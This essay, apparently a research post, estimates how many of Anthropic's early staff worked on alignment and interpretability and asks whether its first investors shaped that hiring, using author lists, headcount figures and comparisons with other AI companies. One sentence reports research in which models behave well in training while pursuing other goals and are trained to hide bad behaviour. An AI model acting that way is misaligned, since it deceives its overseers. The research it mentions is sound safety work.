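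Both projects count as safety research even under the narrow definition. Askell and colleagues warned that future systems might produce "truly devastating results", and thought that repeated failure to align current models would be a good argument for building larger ones more cautiously. Both projects also built on work that Amodei and Olah had done at OpenAI.

### How many of the staff worked on safety?

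The alignment paper has 22 authors, all of whom also wrote the interpretability paper, along with Neel Nanda, Tom Conerly and Liane Lovitt. The alignment paper's acknowledgements thank four more people for supporting the project, including Daniela Amodei, bringing the total to 29. The interpretability paper's acknowledgements include a few others who may have been employees, but they are listed together with researchers from elsewhere, so this count excludes them.

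The 25 names on the author lists are closer to a list of Anthropic's technical staff than to a list of its safety team. The two papers are about very different subjects and appeared in the same month, yet they share 22 authors, so Anthropic seems to have put most of its technical staff on both. The interpretability paper's contribution list credits Conerly and Lovitt, for example, only with testing explanations and giving feedback.

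The contribution statements are more useful, so the table sorts the 29 people by the work these statements describe. For Clark, it uses his known role in policy, because the papers mention only his advice.

| Main work in late 2021 | People | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Olah, Elhage, Olsson, Nanda | 4 |
| Alignment experiments and tests | Askell, Bai, Chen, Ganguli | 4 |
| Alignment, in a supporting role or alongside other work on models | Kaplan, Mann, Drain, Kernion | 4 |
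| Policy | Clark | 1 |
| Training models, computing systems and data | Brown, McCandlish, Henighan, Joseph, Jones, DasSarma, Hernandez, Hatfield-Dodds, Ndousse | 9 |
| Management, support or unclear | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Lovitt, Conerly, Loke, Rogalski, Telleen-Lawton | 7 |

Some of these decisions are debatable. Kaplan conceived and led the alignment project, but he also helped lead the training of the company's models. Dawn Drain tested whether alignment made models worse at writing code, and also trained the code models. Mann built most of the interface people used to rate the models' answers, led data collection and worked on the training system. Jackson Kernion improved the alignment tests and found workers to use the interface, but he is not listed as a core contributor.

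The papers' contributor labels give a similar count. Askell and colleagues mark six people as core research contributors (Askell, Bai, Chen, Drain, Ganguli and Mann), and Elhage and colleagues mark three (Elhage, Nanda and Olsson). Adding Kaplan and Olah, who led the projects, makes eleven, which is within the table's range of 8 to 12 for the narrow count.

Anthropic's total headcount is also uncertain. The company had at least the 29 named people in December 2021, and about 40 employees when it announced its Series B four months later. The next table gives safety staff as a share of each total.

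| Who counts as safety staff | Number | Share of 29 | Share of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow count, clear cases only | 8 | 28% | 20% |
| Narrow count, including the mixed and supporting roles | 12 | 41% | 30% |
| Broad count, which adds policy | 13 | 45% | 33% |
| Every author of either paper | 25 | 86% | 63% |

The figures in the last column are probably too low, because they assume that nobody outside the 29 worked on safety. The share of the 29 may be too high, because people who worked on office management or recruitment were less likely to appear in a research paper. Between a quarter and two-fifths of Anthropic's staff probably worked mainly on alignment or interpretability at the end of 2021.

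The broad count adds only Clark to the narrow one, because Anthropic was still building its policy and societal impacts teams in April 2022. Deep Ganguli's experiments on toxic language could also be classed as societal impacts work, but he is already in the narrow count. The important decision at this stage was whether to count the engineers.

There is a fair case for counting them. Elhage and colleagues wrote that all their interpretability research depended on having models to study, including large ones, although the models in the paper were tiny. They also needed special software to look inside these models, which Nelson Elhage built with help from Brown, McCandlish and Olah. An alignment researcher at a university could not easily have run the same experiments. The largest model that Askell and colleagues used had 52 billion parameters, almost a third as many as GPT-3.

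But Anthropic would have needed these engineers even if it had cared only about profit. Elhage and colleagues reported that "the majority of Anthropic's technical staff" had contributed to the system for training models, which could also train models for customers. Askell and colleagues acknowledged that some of their findings might help people build more capable AI without regard for safety. The narrow count is more useful for judging whether investors changed whom Anthropic hired, because it leaves out people whom nearly any AI company would have wanted.

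Even the narrow count is imperfect, because a contribution statement describes what somebody did for one project, and people in a company of 30 or 40 often do several jobs. Yuntao Bai, for example, might have worked on preference models in the spring of 2021 and on something else in the autumn. We also don't know what Anthropic called these jobs when it advertised them.

### How many arrived before the Series A?

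The seven founders were there from the beginning, and at least four other people from OpenAI had joined them by 2 June 2021. All the founders except Daniela Amodei are among the 25 authors. If the four others are too, at least ten authors had arrived by about the time of the announcement. The other 15 might have come before or after it.

The interpretability researchers probably started early. Elhage and colleagues wrote that their framework came out of conversations and experiments "over the last year" between Elhage, Olah, Nanda and Catherine Olsson. If that phrase is literal, the work began around the turn of 2021, several months before the Series A. But authors use such phrases loosely, and some of the four may have joined the conversations later, though Olah, as a founder, was certainly there at the start.

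The alignment project must also have been under way for some time by December. Anthropic had to build a training system, train models of seven sizes, build an interface, recruit and train workers to use it, and run dozens of comparisons. It could hardly have done all this with people who arrived in October. But the evidence is equally consistent with work that ran from June to November and work that began in February.

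Anthropic grew from seven founders in January 2021 to about 40 employees 15 months later, adding about 2.2 people a month on average. If it grew steadily, it had roughly 18 people at the end of May and 31 at the beginning of December. The papers name 29 people, close to the December estimate, which suggests that growth was roughly steady. By this estimate, about three-fifths of the December staff already worked there when Anthropic announced the Series A.

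If safety staff joined at the same rate as everyone else, 5 to 7 of the 8 to 12 people in the narrow count would have been at Anthropic by the end of May. The true number could easily be two or three higher or lower, because in a group this small, hiring one friend from a previous job can change the result.

Anthropic also used the May 2021 announcement to recruit researchers, engineers and "operational experts" to carry out its research plan, and pointed readers to job postings on its website. Some of the people in the December papers probably answered these advertisements. There is no public hiring plan from before the founders' first talks with investors, so we can't tell whether the company had always meant to fill the same number of safety posts.

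All 29 people were at work at least three months before Anthropic announced its Series B. Even if some of the money arrived early, in late 2021, the research was mostly complete by then. His influence on safety staffing must therefore have been on the hires of 2022 or on what the existing researchers were able to do.

Anthropic published papers on two large safety projects more than a year before it released Claude, which supports Nolan's report that the company had a safety team before it had a product.

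Nolan also reported that most early employees came from the AI safety community, and many from effective altruism. This is harder to check, and it doesn't mean that most of them had safety jobs, since someone can join a company because they fear AI and then work on keeping its computers running. At the end of 2021, most of the staff may well have come from the safety community while only a minority did alignment or interpretability research.

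### Growth from 40 employees to 5,300

Anthropic roughly doubled in size in the nine months after its Series B. The Information's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* reported that the company grew from 85 employees at the start of the year to 300 at the time of writing. The article seems to date from late 2023, because it gives OpenAI 770 employees, the number widely reported that November. This fits Anthropic's decision to stay small until July 2023.

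EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) takes later figures from the company's registration filing. Anthropic had roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 on 30 September 2026.

The last column of the table shows how many safety staff the company would have needed at each date to keep the narrow share between 20% and 30%, the range for spring 2022. These are not estimates of how many it had.

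| Date | Employees | Source | Safety staff needed for a share of 20% to 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | At least 11 | Moss | Too uncertain to calculate |
| December 2021 | At least 29 | The two papers | Not applicable |
| April 2022 | About 40 | Anthropic | 8 to 12 |
| Start of 2023 | 85 | The Information | 17 to 26 |
| Late 2023 | 300 | The Information | 60 to 90 |
| End of 2024 | About 940 | EconoTimes | 188 to 282 |
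| September 2026 | About 5,300 | EconoTimes | 1,060 to 1,590 |

Anthropic is very unlikely to employ more than a thousand alignment and interpretability researchers, because the field is small. The company's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times what it had been a year earlier, and growth like that requires salespeople, lawyers, accountants, customer support staff and many product engineers. The number of safety researchers has surely risen a great deal since 2022, but their share of the company's staff has almost certainly fallen.

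Three former employees and two other people familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. This could be because the share of safety staff fell, but it could also have happened with a constant share if the company had grown to the point where most people no longer knew each other.

No published estimate of the current safety share seems to include its method, and nobody outside the company has audited one. Searching a professional networking site for Anthropic employees with "alignment" or "safety" in their job titles would miss some safety researchers, because Anthropic calls many of its researchers and engineers "member of technical staff", whatever they work on. Counting paper authors would instead include some people who don't work on safety, as the 2021 papers show.

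Headcount is also a poor measure of how much computing power the safety researchers get. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic spent $3.2 billion on personnel in the first half of 2026 and $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure. A team of 50 people with plenty of computing power might do more useful safety research than a team of 100 without it.

### The conflicting figures for 2026

Two figures for Anthropic's headcount from around June 2026, both from weaker sources than the filing, differ by about a factor of two. *Anthropic IPO Date, Price, and Valuation* (2026), on the website of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, gives 2,500 employees, while Mentat's *The first frontier lab files* (2026) gives roughly 5,000.

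BitMEX's figure of 2,500 is probably an old one that somebody copied without its date. If it were right, Anthropic would have hired about 2,800 people between June and the end of September, more than in its whole history before that.

Mentat's number is closer, though perhaps a little high. Anthropic added an average of about 208 people a month between the end of 2024 and September 2026. Counting back at that rate gives 4,500 employees at the beginning of June, while assuming a constant monthly percentage growth rate gives about 3,800. The real number was probably around 4,000, and "roughly 5,000" may have been rounded up.

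The figure of 5,300 for September is much better supported. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) gives revenue of $6.6 million per employee over the previous year. With 5,300 employees, total revenue would be about $35 billion. With 2,500, it would be only $16.5 billion, hardly more than Anthropic took in during the first six months of 2026. The filing's ratio must therefore be based on a headcount of about 5,300. Nolan's figure of "more than 5,000" in November is consistent with this.

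### Safety teams and later hires

At least three people who later worked on safety at Anthropic were already in touch with its researchers in 2021. "A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment" thanks Samuel Bowman, then a professor at New York University, and Jan Leike for comments on a draft. "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" thanks both men and Evan Hubinger, who then worked at MIRI. Bowman joined Anthropic in 2022, Hubinger in 2023 and Leike in 2024.

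Anthropic recruited Ivan Vendrov in the autumn of 2022. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Vendrov (2026) recalls that he was also considering a two-month contract with OpenAI's governance team, and that one of Anthropic's founders talked to him at length about how to make AI go well. He joined in a junior role. Vendrov wrote this four years later, mostly from memory, and changed some personal details. A count of safety staff based on background would include him, but one based on work would depend on what he did after he arrived.

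Leike is the best-known safety researcher to have moved to Anthropic. He led OpenAI's "superalignment" team with Ilya Sutskever and resigned in May 2024, complaining publicly that the company had put new products ahead of safety. Later that month he joined Anthropic to lead a team working on scalable oversight, one of the five problems in the 2016 research agenda, and on using AI to do alignment research. John Schulman, who had helped write that agenda, followed him from OpenAI in August.

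The interpretability team grew earlier. In December 2021 it had four main researchers. The paper it published in October 2023 had more than 20 authors, most of whom had not been on the 2021 paper. Some were engineers who supported the research, so the team was smaller than the author list, but it had clearly grown to several times its 2021 size within two years. Much of this growth happened after FTX collapsed.

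Anthropic's safeguards team developed for a different reason. It writes and enforces the rules against misusing Claude, and it belongs only in the broad count. Before the company had customers, there was almost nobody to enforce rules against, but now there is a great deal of this work. According to Fried, between 5% and 7% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who were breaking its policies or terms of service. At that rate, these customers would have paid the company at least $800 million in the first half of the year. Some outside experts believe many of them were competitors who used Claude's answers to train their own models.

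Any company selling AI on this scale would need people to deal with misuse, if only to protect its business. The safeguards team has grown as the product has grown, without early funders having to ask for it. So although the broad count was almost the same as the narrow one in 2021, it has probably become a much worse measure of how much Anthropic's concern about catastrophe affects its hiring.

Some later recruits came from organisations that the early funders had supported. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced that he would join Anthropic in mid-November 2025 after almost seven years at Open Philanthropy. He had led a team there that studied how soon powerful AI might arrive and how dangerous it might be. Karnofsky, also from Open Philanthropy, had joined Anthropic in January 2025. Moskovitz had funded their work on AI risk for years before Anthropic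 hired them, so he may have affected its safety staff more as a donor than as an investor.

Joe Carlsmith's new job also shows that the definition has become harder to apply. He was going to help design Claude's character and its constitution, the document that sets out how the model should behave. He probably belongs in the narrow count, because somebody has to decide what an aligned model should do, but Claude's character is also part of what customers pay for. Askell had worked on a similar problem in 2021, when there was no product and her job could not have been mistaken for marketing.

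A list of hires will overstate the number of safety staff at any one time, because people leave. Nanda left in 2022 and later led interpretability research at Google DeepMind. Schulman stayed for about six months. In September 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned over safety. On the day of the stock market listing, he spoke outside Anthropic's headquarters to more than 100 protesters who wanted a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI.

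## Would Anthropic have hired differently with other investors?

The early funders could have increased Anthropic's safety staff without asking for it. An investor who doesn't need quick profits leaves the founders more time for research, and safety researchers may be more willing to join a company whose investors they trust. Tallinn and Moskovitz had also spent years funding the field from which Anthropic recruited. How much this mattered depends on what the founders would have done with other investors' money.

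### Time without revenue targets

Amodei could say in 2021 that Anthropic would "concentrate on research in the immediate term" partly because his investors did not object. In the same announcement, the company said it would later deploy its systems "in a way that benefits people", but gave no date. Investors could therefore expect a product eventually.

In a 2023 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Pausing the AI Revolution*, Tallinn described his pitch to founders. He said that because he invests his own money and has no boss, he can give up profits more easily than a venture fund if he thinks that will do some good. For example, he would not push for a defence contract if a founder felt uneasy about it. He said founders usually liked this pitch. He was describing his general approach, not a conversation with Amodei, but he had probably told Amodei something similar.

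A venture fund that wanted a chatbot by 2022 would more likely have reduced the help safety researchers got from other staff than the number of safety researchers. Salaries were a small part of what Anthropic could afford, so it could have hired ten product engineers without dismissing anyone who worked on interpretability. But nine of the 29 people named in the December 2021 papers mainly trained models or managed computing systems and data, and both safety projects depended on them. If half of them had spent the year preparing a product, the alignment researchers might have had fewer models to test or waited longer for them.

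The share of safety staff would also have fallen sooner. Releasing Claude in 2022 instead of 2023 would have required a company of about 40 people to hire customer support and sales staff. With ten more employees and the same 8 to 12 people in the narrow count, the share would have dropped from 20–30% to 16–24%.

### Whom the investors' names could reassure

Tallinn thinks it plausible that Anthropic's "aligned" investors helped it to recruit, but he isn't sure. In April 2026 he told the podcast Manifold that a reputation for caution is useful because many talented researchers understand that AI could get out of hand, so a leader who dismisses the danger has more trouble hiring them. As some evidence, he cited the huge sums that Mark Zuckerberg had paid to recruit researchers to Meta. But Meta was also trying to catch up with its competitors, which would have been expensive whatever Zuckerberg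 thought about the danger.

Tallinn's argument is about the people who run a company and applies less well to investors. Amodei and Olah had published safety research for years, so a nervous applicant could judge Anthropic by their work. The first recruits from OpenAI had worked with the founders, so they had little need for Tallinn's opinion of them.

The narrow count at the end of 2021 has eight clear cases. Olah was a founder and Askell had come from OpenAI, which leaves six people whom a trusted investor might have reassured. Including the four people in mixed or supporting roles raises that number only to eight, because Kaplan was a founder and Mann had come from OpenAI. Both figures are generous, since some of these people probably joined before the deal and others may have cared only about the research.

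One employee who joined in 2021 has said he did so because he thought Anthropic was an extraordinarily good way to help make AI go well. Before joining, he wrote down commitments about when he would quit, and he added others as new issues came up. The examples he gave in 2025 include a serious violation of the company's scaling policy and the abolition of its trust without a good replacement. He didn't mention the investors, but he was answering a critic of the company four years after joining, so the omission is only weak evidence that they had been unimportant to him.

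Other people influenced applicants more directly than the investors did. The 2025 critic complained that leading figures in the safety community had encouraged engineers to apply, and that the careers charity 80,000 Hours was still recommending Anthropic. Open Philanthropy has been one of the charity's largest funders. Moskovitz may therefore have helped Anthropic recruit by funding careers advice as well as by lending his name to the list of investors.

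An investor's name can also reassure people more than it should. Tallinn was ambivalent about creating another AI company, but a researcher reading the Series A announcement would have seen only that he had led the round. The critic suggested that Tallinn publish his doubts before investing in a company, so that engineers thinking of applying would know what to watch for.

### Grants to people Anthropic later hired

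The funders' donations are better documented than the effect of their names on hiring. According to Kahn, by 2020 Tallinn had given money to MIRI and was a prominent donor to the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford. Evan Hubinger worked at MIRI, where he studied the possibility that a model might behave well in training while pursuing some other goal. He joined Anthropic in 2023 and led closely related experiments in which his team trained models to hide bad behaviour. Neel Nanda interned at the Future of Humanity Institute before he joined Anthropic.

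Open Philanthropy had more connections of this kind. Catherine Olsson worked there before she moved to Anthropic, where she and Nanda were two of the four main interpretability researchers in December 2021. Open Philanthropy also funded fellowships for doctoral students in machine learning, and at least three of the ten it chose in 2020 later worked at Anthropic. Of these, Stanislav Fort had co-written one of the company's alignment papers by April 2022. Ethan Perez arrived that year and used language models to write tests of other models' behaviour. Alex Tamkin came later and studied the effects of AI on society, so he belongs only in the broad count.

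These cases don't show that the grants produced the researchers, because the fellows were already promising students at good universities and most would presumably have finished their doctorates with other money. The grants may have done more to keep them interested in safety and introduce them to people with the same interest. But a grant didn't guarantee a lasting interest in safety. Aidan Gomez, a fellow chosen in 2019, co-founded the AI company Cohere and has called debates about human extinction from AI an absurd use of time.

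The effect of the grants also didn't depend on who invested in Anthropic. If an ordinary venture fund had led the Series A, Perez would still have had his fellowship and Hubinger would still have worked at MIRI. Moskovitz and Tallinn deserve some credit for the supply of safety researchers, as donors rather than as investors.

Tallinn had once paid a company more directly for safety work. He gave cryptocurrency worth about $434,000 in January 2018 and another $316,000 in March 2020 to Faculty AI, a London firm in which he already owned shares. Marc Warner, Faculty's chief executive, told Kahn that the money had helped the firm hire several AI safety experts. They worked on problems such as bias and privacy, but Tallinn hoped that making current systems easier to understand would also help with much more powerful ones later.

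Tallinn's donation to Faculty is the clearest case of his money leading a company to hire safety staff. Faculty sold data analysis to companies and governments, and might not have funded safety research without it. There is no sign that he made a similar gift to Anthropic, and he had less reason to, because its founders had already put safety research at the centre of their plans.

### The dispute over replacing the early funders

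The 2025 critic argued that Anthropic would have had a harder time starting up without Tallinn and Moskovitz. He thought the company could have lost much of its support if the wider safety community had also refused to help. He admitted that refusing would have alienated the founders and ended the community's influence over them, but he would still have preferred people to work together to stop another company from trying to build AGI.

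Tallinn replied that the founders would certainly not have found it harder to set up the company or raise an equivalent sum. He thought venture capitalists would probably have funded Anthropic from the start, as they had funded other companies founded by people from OpenAI. The critic then conceded that the founders could probably have raised a few hundred million dollars anyway. Their remaining disagreement was mainly about whether investing had been wise.

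Financings from the following year mostly support Tallinn:

| Company | Founders' previous employers | Date announced | Amount | Lead investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | OpenAI | May 2021 | $124 million | Tallinn |
| Cohere | Mainly Google | September 2021 | $40 million | Index Ventures |
| Cohere | Mainly Google | February 2022 | $125 million | Tiger Global |
| Adept | OpenAI and Google | April 2022 | $65 million | Greylock and Addition |

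Cohere's second round in the table was almost exactly the size of Anthropic's Series A, but it came nine months later, when Cohere already had a product. Adept is a closer comparison because it was new, and it raised about half as much as Anthropic. Amodei's group had built GPT-3, the most impressive language model of the time, so it could probably have done better than Adept. It is less certain that the group could have raised $124 million in the spring of 2021 with no product planned.

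Karen Hao's reporting suggests that other investors would have been harder to find. In *Empire of AI*, she concluded that, apart from OpenAI and its backers, companies and investors did not put unlimited money into larger models until after ChatGPT. She was mainly writing about much larger sums, so she and Tallinn could both be right. Her point applies better to the Series B. Inflection AI, a new company with famous founders, disclosed in May 2022 that it had raised $225 million, less than half of what Bankman-Fried's group put into Anthropic. Amodei might have replaced Tallinn fairly easily in 2021 and still struggled to replace Bankman-Fried a year later.

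Tallinn has a reason to favor his answer, since it clears him of speeding up AI. The critic also has a reason to think that support from people who worry about AI was essential, because he wants them to withhold it from such companies. His concession about venture money is more persuasive because it weakened his own case.

His argument about the community was stronger. Most of Anthropic's early employees came from it, by Nolan's account, and a general refusal to work there would have been much harder to overcome than the loss of one investor. Tallinn and Moskovitz probably could not have caused such a refusal by declining to invest. Wei Dai turned the company down without any visible effect on its recruitment. Tallinn and Moskovitz were far more prominent, and Open Philanthropy funded much of the field, so a public objection from Moskovitz might have carried some weight. But such an objection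 is hard to imagine, because Karnofsky, who helped to run Open Philanthropy, was married to Daniela Amodei, one of Anthropic's founders.

Replacement money, if available, would have come from people with different views. Tallinn wrote that venture capitalists tend to deny that AI could destroy humanity, because they are used to assuming that startups do more good than harm. Such investors would not have asked for alignment researchers, but they might still have paid for them if they believed that Amodei would eventually build something valuable.

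### DeepMind, with some of the same money

Tallinn's investment in DeepMind, the London company that Google bought in 2014, shows what he could do with different founders. Tallinn dates his fear of AI to a conversation with Yudkowsky in March 2009, the year before DeepMind existed, though Kahn traced it to the DeepMind investment. He told The Cognitive Revolution that he walked up to Demis Hassabis, one of DeepMind's founders, at a conference. He invested in research companies such as DeepMind to influence them from the inside, and he tried to buy "just enough to have a voice" without speeding them up.

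By his own account, he missed DeepMind's first funding round, invested in the next two and ended up with only about 1% of the company. Its biggest early backer was Peter Thiel, the American investor, who provided £1.4 million of the first £2 million, according to 1843's *DeepMind and Google*. Yudkowsky, part of the circle that feared AI, had helped the founders to meet Thiel, according to a *Book Review* of Sebastian Mallaby's history of the company. But Thiel had said in 2009 that he worried less about a robot uprising than about advanced AI taking too long to arrive.

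Tallinn had one vote on DeepMind's board of at least six. Companies House's filing list, *DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED*, records his departure and those of founders Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman under 3 February 2014. Its *Company Overview for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED (07386350)* shows that Suleyman actually resigned on 24 January. Google evidently replaced the board when it bought the company. With a 1% stake, Tallinn could not have stopped the sale, and his share of the reported $600 million would have been about $6 million.

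DeepMind still built a substantial safety team. TIME reports that Legg has led DeepMind's work on technical AGI safety. He called AI the biggest risk of the century in a 2011 interview, so he didn't need Tallinn to persuade him of the danger. Geoffrey Irving, who had proposed the debate method with Christiano and Amodei, moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in 2019. DeepMind's AGI safety and alignment researchers reported that their team grew by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% in the first part of 2024, about ten years after Tallinn left the board.

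That growth suggests that a founder who cares about safety can keep hiring for it under a very large commercial owner, but ownership may still make a difference. The safety team remained a small part of an organisation with thousands of employees, whereas alignment and interpretability researchers made up roughly 20% to 30% of Anthropic in the spring of 2022. Some of this gap comes from size, since Anthropic's share has almost certainly fallen as it has grown.

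Tallinn also invested in Vicarious at around the same time. Vicarious, too, began with hopes of building general AI, but it turned to industrial robots, and a robotics company owned by Google's parent bought it in 2022. It never became an important centre of safety research, so having Tallinn as a shareholder wasn't enough to produce a large safety team.

He has since become modest about what he can achieve as an investor. In an earlier interview with Manifold, probably from 2024, he said he had not told Amodei to stop because it "wouldn't work". He also said he had always been a small investor, which is hard to reconcile with leading Anthropic's Series A. In April 2026 he told Manifold that he had turned down a seat on Anthropic's board because it would have been a conflict of interest with his work at the Future of Life Institute. He said he didn't think he could make a company do something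 it didn't want to do. He also said that each stakeholder had less say as Anthropic's board grew, and that he had played no direct part in the company's decision to delay releasing Mythos, a powerful model.

### Safety-minded founders with venture money

Safe Superintelligence is the closest thing to an Anthropic with ordinary investors. Ilya Sutskever, who had led OpenAI's superalignment team with Jan Leike, founded it in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They planned to build only a safe superintelligence and wanted a business model that would protect their work from short-term commercial pressure.

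Three months later the company raised $1 billion from Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia and other investors, when it had ten employees and no product. It raised about $2 billion more in April 2025. Gross left for Meta that summer, and Sutskever became chief executive. In November 2025, when the company still had no product, Sutskever said he might release something earlier than he had planned, because he now saw more value in introducing the public to powerful AI gradually.

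Safe Superintelligence's financing shows that some venture capitalists will pay for years of research without revenue. That weakens the claim that Anthropic needed unusual investors to get the same freedom. But Sutskever raised his money after ChatGPT had made AI the most attractive investment in technology, while Amodei had to raise his 18 months before ChatGPT's release. Safe Superintelligence is also almost useless for comparing staff numbers. It treats safety and capability as a single problem and has published very little, so outsiders can't tell who would belong in the narrow count.

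### Founders with other priorities

Cohere better shows what venture investors funded in 2021. Gomez and his co-founders built language models for businesses and offered them to customers early. Seraphina Goldfarb-Tarrant later led the company's safety team, and its 2025 safety framework concentrated on risks that business customers could already observe. Most of that work falls under the broad count. Index Ventures and Tiger Global may have preferred this approach, but Gomez did too, so the investors don't explain it.

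Two former Google researchers founded Character.AI in late 2021 and opened its chatbots to the public in September 2022. Andreessen Horowitz led its $150 million funding round in March 2023. In October 2024, when a mother sued the company over her 14-year-old son's suicide, the company said it had hired a head of trust and safety and a head of content policy within the previous six months. Both founders had returned to Google by then. In late 2025 the company barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its chatbots.

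Character.AI seems to have hired for safety in response to harm, public pressure and the number of young people using its product. Anthropic had alignment researchers before it had any users. Venture money may have encouraged Character.AI to grow quickly. But its founders had left Google because it was too cautious to release a chatbot, so they probably would have done much the same with Tallinn's money.

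### The same founders with later investors

Anthropic's later funding rounds allow one comparison in which the founders stayed the same but the investors changed. In May 2023 Spark Capital, an ordinary venture firm, led a $450 million round, and Google and Amazon later invested billions. Over the next year and a half, Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy, enlarged the interpretability team and hired Leike and Schulman. The founders evidently did not need investors who feared AI in order to keep hiring safety researchers.

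By then, though, they had a reputation to protect and a staff that expected such research. The early funders may have helped them get there by giving them two years without pressure to sell anything. Spark Capital also invested in a company already known for safety, and anyone who strongly disliked that could have put their money elsewhere.

All these comparisons have similar problems. DeepMind raised its first £2 million when few investors took AGI seriously, and Safe Superintelligence raised $1 billion when almost all investors did. Founders who worry about AI tend to look for investors who share the worry, so the effects of founders and investors are hard to separate. The comparisons lack a group like Amodei's that took ordinary venture money in 2021 and published enough for outsiders to count its safety researchers. With only a handful of companies, one unusual founder could reverse the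 pattern.

The cases are limited evidence, but they suggest that founders affect safety hiring more than investors do. Legg's team grew under Google, Vicarious never built a comparable one even though Tallinn was a shareholder, and Anthropic kept hiring safety researchers after Spark invested. If venture capitalists had funded Anthropic in 2021, it would probably have hired most of the same people to work on alignment and interpretability, though it might have lost a few who trusted Tallinn or Moskovitz. It might well have released Claude in 2022, and those researchers would then have been a smaller share of a larger, busier company.
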